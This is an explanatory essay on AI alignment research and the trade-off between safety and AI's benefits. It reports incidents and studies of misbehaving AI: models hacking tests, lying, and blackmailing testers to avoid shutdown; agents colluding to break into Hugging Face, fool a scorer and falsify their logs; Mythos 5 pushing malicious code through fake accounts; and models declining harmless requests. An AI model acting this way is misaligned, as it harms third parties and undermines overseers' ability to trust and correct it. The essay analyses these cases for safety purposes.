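# AI alignment as an urgent research problem, and the risk of giving up AI's benefits out of fear

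## Two claims about what AI research should put first

AI alignment is the problem of making the goals and behavior of an artificial intelligence (AI) system match what people intend and value. Researchers who work on it often call it the most important unsolved problem in their field. Some of them also share an old concern that too much attention to AI's dangers could delay or stop technology that would save lives. Most of the researchers who made alignment a stated priority, roughly between 2014 and 2017, held both views, although the two are often attributed to opposing camps.

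### A robot that follows its instructions

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot vacuum cleaner, an example from a textbook that Russell co-wrote. An owner tells the robot to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the robot can empty its own dirt container. It scores highest by sucking up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and sucking it up again. If the room holds 100 grams of dirt, cleaning it once scores 100. Cleaning it ten times, with a dump between rounds, scores 1,000 but leaves the floor no cleaner than it was after the first round. This happens without any malfunction, because the instruction counted dirt collected and the owner wanted a clean floor.

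Capability means what an AI system can do, regardless of what it is inclined to do. A stronger motor makes the robot vacuum more capable, but it also lets the robot fit more rounds of dumping into an hour, which raises its score without helping the owner. Value alignment, or just alignment, is the fit between the system's aims and the owner's. This robot is misaligned because it pursues an aim that neither its designers nor its owner intended. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole, which leaves open whose values count. Those values can conflict. For example, a system that perfectly serves a burglar is aligned with him but not with the people he robs.

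AI safety is the broader work of preventing serious harm from AI. It covers misalignment and two problems that rewriting the vacuum's instruction would not fix: misuse (a stranger hijacks the camera to watch the house) and accidents (a faulty sensor sends the vacuum down the stairs).

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. "General" means that one model can do many kinds of task. An agent is an AI model that takes many steps on its own to complete a task, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code.

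AI has changed considerably since 2023, when Burden and colleagues could still describe the leading models as inconsistent in reasoning and not much use for practical tasks. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) was describing agents that act directly on the systems they connect to, and developers who use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests. New models had increased the number of real security holes found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. On some benchmarks of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons, models had overtaken experts with doctorates. By December 2026, AI had also proved theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. So when people in 2026 argue over a misaligned system, they often mean one that can write software, use other people's computers and work for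 long stretches without anyone watching each step.

### From Wiener to the value alignment problem

The worry is much older than these systems. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described it in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He started from checkers programs that learned from records of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who had programmed them. He concluded that a machine can outdo its designer at a task, and do it so fast that people understand what happened only afterwards.

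Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wrote that if people cannot step in before the machine has finished, they need to be certain they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". A wrong purpose is only a nuisance in a slow machine with an off switch, or in the vacuum, which its owner can pick up. The wrong purpose becomes dangerous when the machine is too fast, or its effects too permanent, for anyone to correct. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, treat Wiener's sentence as an early version of the modern problem.

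According to Burden and colleagues, the subject stayed speculative for the next four decades. In 1965 I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design still better machines. He added that it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute to build safe advanced AI, citing the enormous good it could do. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought concern about advanced AI to a wide audience.

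It was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who put it in terms that AI researchers use every day. A standard way to build an AI system is to give it an objective, a formula that scores outcomes, and have it search for the highest score. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, asked what happens when the formula leaves something out. Suppose the system can influence *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. The system will often push the leftover variables to extreme values, because the objective gives it no reason to hold back, and even a tiny gain on a variable that counts is worth any loss on one that does not. In the vacuum's case, the number of times it dumps its container is a leftover variable. "You get exactly what you ask for, not what you want," Russell wrote. (The word "often" is needed. If pushing a leftover variable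 gains the system nothing, it has no reason to push.)

In a passage of the same comment, reproduced by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Russell called this the value alignment problem and proposed that the field change its goal from intelligence alone to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". Russell compared this to nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containing the reaction as part of their own job. Russell also wrote that no one in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and that such regulation seemed both infeasible and misdirected given AI's potential benefits.

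In a 2015 essay for Edge, an online magazine, Russell criticized a habit that had let researchers ignore the problem. They took the objective as given from outside, so when the machine did something stupid, they could say that its decisions were excellent and only the objective was wrong. Russell replied that nobody would accept that excuse from a person. He was optimistic overall, partly because firms that want to sell household robots will have to solve some of the problem anyway. But he acknowledged that no one yet understood how much an increase in capability magnifies the harm from a small error in alignment.

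### The 2015 letter

In January 2015 a group of AI researchers signed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. More than 11,000 people have signed it since, including all three founders of DeepMind, the heads of several corporate laboratories, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. These signatories would agree on rather little about AI risk today.

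They could all sign because the letter asks for research into making AI beneficial and doesn't ask anyone to slow down or stop. Its central sentence gives AI's great potential as the reason to study "how to reap its benefits while avoiding potential pitfalls", so the benefits are also the reason to study the pitfalls. The signatories thought the end of disease and poverty "not unfathomable". They wanted researchers to keep working on capability, but "not only on making AI more capable"; they also wanted work on getting the most good out of it for society. Later readers remember the demand that follows, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The same institute's 2023 letter, by contrast, called for a pause.

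Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote the research document that went with the letter. They split the technical work into verification ("Did I build the system right?"), validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security against outside attackers, and control, meaning whether people can still correct a system once it is running. An engineer could prove mathematically that the dumping vacuum collects as much dirt as possible, but it would still be a failure of validity. They expected worse trouble with more general systems, and pointed out that no one could write an objective that captures even a single body of law, since laws rely on readers who already share the background values.

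They argued that spending money on this was justified even if highly capable AI was unlikely, as long as the chance was not negligible, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They also worried about losing AI's benefits. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, they wrote, the makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. One of their tests for a good AI policy was whether it avoided stifling desirable technology. Some people had nonetheless called the agenda "anti-AI", a label the three authors "vigorously contest".

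### From a letter to a research programme

The letter said what to work on in broad terms. A year later a team from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley turned part of it into problems that a graduate student could start on. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about "accidents", by which they meant any unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, so that the dumping vacuum would count as one. They sorted accidents by where the design went wrong, and used an imaginary office-cleaning robot throughout:

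| Where the design goes wrong | Research problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quicker route |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| The objective is right but too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the candy wrappers |
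| The robot learns badly | Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| The robot learns badly | Distributional shift | Use office habits on a factory floor |

Each problem is harder to fix than it looks. The obvious way to prevent side effects is to penalise the robot for changing the room, by subtracting the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the room's present state s_i and its starting state s_0. But the robot would then also resist changes it did not cause, such as a person moving a chair. Another approach is to compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing. This fails when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing means dropping it.

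Amodei and colleagues preferred problems like these to discussions of superintelligent machines, which they thought led to imprecise speculation. They also expected the problems to grow as systems gained autonomy, since a program that only makes recommendations can do limited harm, while one that controls an industrial process can do irreversible harm. With the spread of AI agents, such autonomy has become common. Amodei and colleagues also thought AI was likely to be "overwhelmingly beneficial for humanity".

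In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered researchers and executives at Asilomar, in California, to agree on principles for AI. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. The tenth principle in the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), "Value Alignment", is that designers should build highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". The preamble again describes AI as offering "amazing opportunities to help and empower people".

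The principle had ninety percent support, but its signers disagreed on the details. Conn (2017) interviewed several of them in *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?* Bengio thought "assured" was too strong, because perfect alignment may be impossible, and would have accepted a promise to do one's best. Toby Walsh wanted to remove "highly", since even a simple autonomous system ought to respect human values. Roman Yampolskiy pointed out that humanity does not agree on its values, and that even the shared ones change. Dan Weld was bothered by a different principle, on not assuming limits to future AI, because it seemed to imply that superhuman machines were close. He feared this would distract people from job losses and from terrorists using AI. So by 2017 alignment had a name, a research agenda and broad support, but nobody had shown how to achieve it, and its supporters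 disagreed about how soon it would matter.

### The two claims

Claim A is that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably pursue what people intend and value, and that finding out is urgent because capabilities are growing faster than the means of controlling them. A person could accept the first part without the second, since alignment could be unsolved but not urgent if powerful AI were a century away. Burden and colleagues state the first part, calling the alignment problem "still open and unsolved". Bengio expressed the second in February 2026, when he said that the gap between the pace of the technology and people's ability to put effective safeguards in place "remains a critical challenge", in a statement carried by AAP in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

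Claim B is that excessive focus on AI's risks could delay beneficial AI or lead developers to abandon it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington (ITIF, 2016) made an early, harsh version of this claim in January 2016, when it gave its annual Luddite Award to the previous year's "alarmists". It named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, both of whom had signed the 2015 letter. ITIF argued that panic discourages investment and frightens policymakers, which erodes support for research. This is plausible, but ITIF cited no AI project that alarm had stopped when it announced the award. Its president, Robert Atkinson, objected only to the talk of doom and acknowledged that Musk was paying for safety research. A milder version came from inside the field later that year. According to GeekWire's summary, the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI warned that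 fear and suspicion would impede work on making AI safe.

Claim B depends heavily on what "excessive" means. If it means "more caution than the benefits justify", the claim is close to true by definition, and the interesting questions are how often people are that cautious and what is lost when they are.

Claims A and B are compatible because the first describes an unsolved problem and the second describes a mistake people could make in responding to it. Russell held both views in 2014, as did Amodei and colleagues in 2016. In a 2026 document whose steering committee includes Russell and Tegmark, Casper and Mindermann worry both that capabilities are outrunning safety and that doubts about safety are keeping people from adopting useful systems.

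A good deal of safety work barely slows development. Telling the vacuum to score the cleanliness of the floor, for example, makes it better aligned and a better vacuum. The claims conflict when more safety means waiting. Suppose a developer has finished a frontier model that would help doctors diagnose disease, and six more months of testing might uncover a dangerous fault. Claim A is a reason to keep testing, while Claim B is a reason to release the model now, because people miss out on its benefits while they wait. Neither claim is enough to decide whether six months is too long or too short, since that depends on how much risk the testing would remove and how much good the model would have done in the meantime.

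The practical disagreement, then, is over how much speed to give up for safety. As early as 1960, Wiener accepted that incomplete knowledge is better than none but doubted "the naive assumption that the faster we rush ahead" with new powers, the better. The amount is hard to settle because people must choose it before the evidence is in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

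## What it would take to solve alignment, and why it is not solved

Solving alignment requires deciding what an AI system should aim at, training the system to have that aim, and checking that the training worked. Each of these can fail while the others succeed. For example, a developer might choose a good aim but fail to train the system to have it, or succeed and have no way to confirm it.

A small example illustrates all three. A programmer's program fails a test (a few lines of code that run the program and check its output), and she tells a coding agent to make the test pass.

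### Deciding what to aim at

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, calls this the normative part of the problem, as opposed to the technical part, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He distinguishes six things an AI system could be aligned with. An agent aligned with the programmer's instructions might rewrite the test so that nothing can fail it. One aligned with her intentions would repair the program. One aligned with her revealed preferences would go by her past choices, so if she had shipped quick patches for years, it would write another. Her ideal preferences are what she would want if she were well informed and reasoning clearly. Her interests are what is good for her, whether she wants it or not. An agent aligned with values would consider what is right, including for other people, and might object if the program's purpose was to spy on customers.

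According to Gabriel, technical researchers largely agree that nobody wants the extreme literalism of the dirt-dumping vacuum. Beyond that the agreement runs out.

Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical part of alignment now and load in whatever values people settle on later. Much of modern training uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to maximise the total. This suits moral theories that also maximise a total, such as utilitarianism, but it suits rights badly, because a right is supposed to hold even when breaking it would raise the total. The choice of training method may therefore limit the choice of values. Developers also can't avoid choosing values by having a model learn them from human behaviour, because they must still decide whose behaviour to use, and how people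 act doesn't prove how they ought to act.

Gabriel argues that solving alignment requires principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than the true moral theory. He considers three ways to find them: look for values that already have wide support, such as human rights; ask what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society; or combine everyone's views by a method like voting. No one has carried any of these through for a frontier model. The 2026 paper *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* still starts from the question of whose values should count.

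This gap matters a great deal for contested requests. What went wrong in 2026 was a failure of training and checking, and the gap matters much less there because hardly anyone thinks it is right to break into an uninvolved company's servers to do better on a test.

### Training a model to have the aim

Developers train current models in stages, and each stage leaves something unverified. In pretraining, a network gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. After this stage, it can continue a helpful answer or a threat, because the collection contains both and nobody has yet given the network an aim.

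Next, people write examples of good answers, and the developers train the network to imitate them. This works well on requests that resemble the examples, but the developers can only guess what the model has learned to do on other requests. For example, fifty honest bug fixes fit the rule "repair the bug", but they also fit "repair the bug when somebody is going to read the code".

Judging answers is quicker than writing them, so the following stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses comparisons. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They fit the scores so that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

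1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean that people pick A half the time, and a 2-point lead for A means that they pick it about 88% of the time. The developers then adjust the main model to raise r − βD, where D measures how far the model has drifted from the version that learned by imitation, and β sets how heavily drift is penalized. Without that penalty, the model tends to produce strange answers that the reward model overrates because people never judged anything like them.

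A reward model measures human approval, so if a coding agent writes 2,000 lines and the person judging them misses a flaw, training rewards the flaw. For the same reason, a confident wrong answer can score higher than a hesitant right one.

AI systems now do much of this judging, guided by written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and the rewritten answers become training examples. A model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its verdicts replace human ones. Anthropic calls the principles for its Claude models a constitution. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style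 (OpenAI, October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). It did so, it said, because more capable models need judgment where instructions run out.

These documents are the companies' own answers to Gabriel's normative question, and publishing them at least lets other people object. But a good document doesn't guarantee that a model trained on it will behave well. The training rewards answers that a grading model rates as consistent with the principles, and the grader may have the same blind spots as the model it grades. Training a model to be cautious can also make it decline harmless requests.

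The last stage is more reinforcement learning, on tasks that a program can score automatically, such as passing a test or finding a hidden file. This stage has made agents good at long jobs, but an agent asked to fix a program can earn the same reward by rewriting the test as by repairing the program. Early models with a lot of this training took such shortcuts. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 "loves hacking test cases", that OpenAI's o3 "lies a lot", and that most models of that generation would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down.

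The training task would be solved if developers had a method that reliably produced the aim they chose, including in situations the training never covered and under strong pressure to score well. So far, their methods produce mostly good behaviour in the situations they thought of.

### Checking that it worked

Leike's team relies mainly on automated auditing. One AI agent gets a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on an illegal market, and tries to draw the model into misconduct. Another model reads the exchange and rates it. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure available. Researchers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, or study the activity inside the network.

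The problem of checking whether a model is aligned would be solved if a misaligned model were very unlikely to pass the checks. If misaligned models would pass too, passing is only weak evidence that a model is aligned.

This is why it matters whether a model suspects a test. A model might break rules whenever it believes a situation is real and behave perfectly whenever it suspects an evaluation. Suppose testers give such a model 20 scenarios. If it has a 50% chance of suspecting a test in each one, independently of the others, it passes all 20 about once in a million tries, so a clean record is excellent evidence that a model isn't of this kind. If the chance is 95%, it passes all 20 about 36% of the time, and a clean record means little. If it always suspects a test, more tests of the same kind add no evidence. Test scenarios in practice also share features that give them away, so the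 chances of catching such a model are lower than this arithmetic suggests.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave exactly as it would have anyway, but the test can't distinguish it from a model that changes its behavior because of the suspicion. Evidence from inside the model can help. Leike reports that Anthropic traced much of Claude Opus 4.5's awareness of tests to one set of training data, which it then removed, and that the final model was both less suspicious and less misaligned. He concludes that test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement in Anthropic's models, and says he can't speak for other developers' models.

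### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an evaluation of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent received software with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters. The instructions ruled out other approaches. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test.

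METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began.

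Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they had no need to steal the answers. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred from it that an automated scorer would go through their records and disqualify flags they had obtained in a forbidden way. Most of their collective effort therefore went into fooling that scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how it worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

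In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, compared this to students who steal an answer key and then try to find and swap the surveillance footage.

Two details suggest that this was not ordinary test-hacking. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, so long as the others learned something, which a system pursuing only its own score would not do. Wijk and colleagues report an OpenAI researcher's suggestion that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents and may have treated messages on the board as instructions. If so, a useful habit from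 training had carried over to a situation where it was unwanted.

The agents also worked on falsifying their own records. At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed an interest in doing so, and around 7% of the transcripts contained commands that were not what they appeared to be. The cases investigators found were small trials. In their reasoning, the agents always considered the automated scorer and never a human reader, but the records would have misled a human too.

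The evaluation was partly to blame. An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks are unintentionally impossible, and agents given those tasks were the most likely to look for a way to cheat. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI said it never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose filters against hacking were turned off for the test.

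The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, but they could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI set the dates in scope, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things given the chance. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although the investigators say that, apart from the removals they note, it took out nothing important to their conclusions.

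The investigators' biggest difficulty was the amount of text they had to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so they gave most of the reading to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. The totals are probably about right, but the account of what the agents in the attack were trying to achieve deserves a bit less confidence.

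### The British test of Mythos 5

The second case came to light two weeks later. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The models had internet access, and some safety filters were off. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed odd data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs across several models, 10 of which included unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In an excerpt published in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, AISI counts 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

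In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Mythos 5 often said in its reasoning that the whole situation was a simulation, which could be an innocent explanation for its behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the situation in a simulated copy. Mythos 5 again frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but the reasons it gave did not support that conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) reports in its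 summary of the work that Mythos 5 did not attack less often when the researchers stated that the target was a real and unrelated person. Other companies' models showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

So when a model explains bad behaviour by writing that "it's only a simulation", this at least sometimes looks more like an excuse than a reason. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that it thinks it is being tested. That seems right, because good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence of alignment, and the same suspicion shouldn't also excuse bad behaviour.

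### Poor security or misalignment?

Some people blamed these cases on careless laboratories. They argued that agents can't attack anyone on the internet if they can't reach it, so the fix is a better-sealed test environment and there is no need to talk about misaligned aims. This argument has a lot of merit. AISI itself holds that an evaluation environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, and it no longer enables internet access by default.

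| Incident | What was wrong with the security | What the models had to go on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Agents meant to be isolated could reach each other and the internet | Rules limiting them to one approach; they recognised the attack as out of scope |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | Internet on by choice, some filters off | A task on a simulated network; in replays, explicit statements that the target was real |
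| Four earlier Claude incidents | A misconfigured test with an unintended internet connection | A statement that they were in a simulation without internet access |

The objection fits the bottom row best. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models got into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The testers had wrongly told the models that nothing was real. One could still wish the models had noticed, but an obedient and well-meaning agent might have done the same.

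Weak security alone does not explain the other two rows well. AISI's figures come close to a controlled comparison, because the security was the same for every model. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), while the other models did so in 1 of their 79 (about 1%). If weak security were the whole explanation, the rates should have been similar, though some of the gap may come from ability, since a weaker model might never have got far enough to misbehave. In the Hugging Face case, the agents knew the rules and organised to get around them. Either better isolation or agents that stayed within their task would have stopped the attack.

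Hardening the test environments won't last as well as fixing the agents' aims. Cotra told Axios that hardening alone is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months and will look for whatever holes remain. That holds only if attackers improve faster than defences, which is not certain, because defenders have AI too. But even if defences keep up, developers eventually have to give agents access to real systems. An agent that handles a company's accounts needs access to them, and a secure test environment can't stop it from doing harm there if its aims are bad. People soon cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to slow AI development, but it is an equally strong reason to work on the agents' aims.

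### "Low risk", and the reason for it

Anthropic assesses the danger from its own models in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The report argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour would probably have been discovered, and that safeguards would probably contain much of what remained. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low", as one reader noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

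METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that "low" was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

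The review was light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. Even so, the reasoning behind the low-risk rating matters more than the rating itself. If a model is safe chiefly because it can't do much damage, it becomes less safe as its developer makes it more capable. The people best placed to check could not establish that the models have good aims, though this does not show that their aims are bad.

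### The case for optimism, and the part not yet met

The conduct that AISI caught declined quickly. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, after testing it in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). The new model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026). Such a large drop within months suggests that developers can train away a problem once they have seen it.

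The new model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, December 2026), reports that in a separate British government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That rate is very near the range where clean results are little evidence of alignment. AISI and Anthropic had already disagreed over a similar pattern in October, after newer models behaved better in replays of the Mythos 5 incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two as split over whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test. Both probably contributed, but nobody has published a way to measure how much each did.

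Leike made the general case for optimism in January 2026, before any of this. In automated audits, each of Anthropic's main 2025 releases was better aligned than the one before, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. A modest amount of extra training data and some new training scenarios were enough to bring one kind of misconduct, which included the blackmail, down to "essentially 0". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post from March, agrees that more capable models have been getting better aligned, but says they aren't improving fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes.

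Leike calls today's work alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, improving a model will be like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. He regards aligning such superhuman systems as an unsolved problem. He proposes that researchers instead build a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they have reason to trust. They could check its work because it would be in their own field, and the model would then take on the harder problem.

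A reader replying to Leike's post objects, with good reason, that human science catches errors because different people make different mistakes, but thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. These mistakes would run through every small judgment about what to measure or which result looks odd, and no independent group would be there to notice them.

Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, had put the pessimistic case two months earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Like Leike, he observes that most current models are "pretty well aligned", but he is less reassured by this. Researchers could see the problems so far in a model's behaviour and then train them away, which is little evidence that they can solve the problems he expects to be hard. These are supervising systems that understand more than their supervisors do, and making sure that good behaviour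 comes from good aims and will carry over to new situations. He worries especially that training on very long tasks may favour models that gather resources and influence, because those help with almost any goal.

A commenter on Hubinger's post answers that there is already evidence about the hard part. Older theories predicted that an intelligent machine would be a ruthless optimiser, but the models people built turned out rather human-like. The commenter grants that training on long tasks will push models to be more single-minded, but doubts that it will push them far enough.

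The events of July count against a simple reading of Leike's trend, though they don't settle the question. One kind of misconduct had fallen to nearly nothing in earlier models, but Mythos 5, which was more capable, behaved badly in a new way in AISI's test. The earlier fixes had not prevented it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had some of the traits Hubinger fears, since they ran for days and persistently pursued a goal that no person had given them. However, they didn't seek power for its own sake, and they wrote down what they were doing in words that people could read. Developers can still use such records to study a model's plans.

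Leike's easy mode may be ending sooner than he expected, though, because of the volume of AI reasoning rather than superhuman intelligence. Wijk and colleagues could understand almost any single page of the agents' reasoning if they worked at it, but there were too many pages for them to read. Only another copy of a model they were investigating could read fast enough. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but they say they might have missed some.

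## Why alignment research is called urgent

The case for treating alignment as urgent rests on four premises: AI capabilities are advancing fast and may speed up, alignment work lags behind them, some failures could not be undone, and effort now lowers the risk. The argument needs all four. If failures could always be undone, people could fix them after they happened, as they did with boilers and cars. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure of the whole argument (0.8⁴). But Russell, Dewey and Tegmark thought any non-negligible chance justified the effort.

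### Capabilities are advancing fast

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text straight after pretraining. A model reads text it has never seen and gives each next token a probability p. Its loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that progress on this measure is key to understanding the advance of AI as a whole.

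*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two joined straight lines to OpenAI's figures, which go back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity improved by roughly 2% a year before the change and roughly 14% a year after it.

The bend may mean less than it appears to. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research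 all at once. If so, the steep line reflects that backlog of research and should flatten during 2027, whereas it should stay steep or get steeper if AI is driving the improvement.

Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. So models improved a lot during the flat stretch before 2026, and the steep stretch since then might not bring a proportionate jump in what they can do. Two broader capability indices show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

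AI capabilities are growing quickly even without a break from the trend. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model can complete. METR once estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about threefold a year. For models released since 2024, *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about three and a half months, or about tenfold growth a year.

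### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

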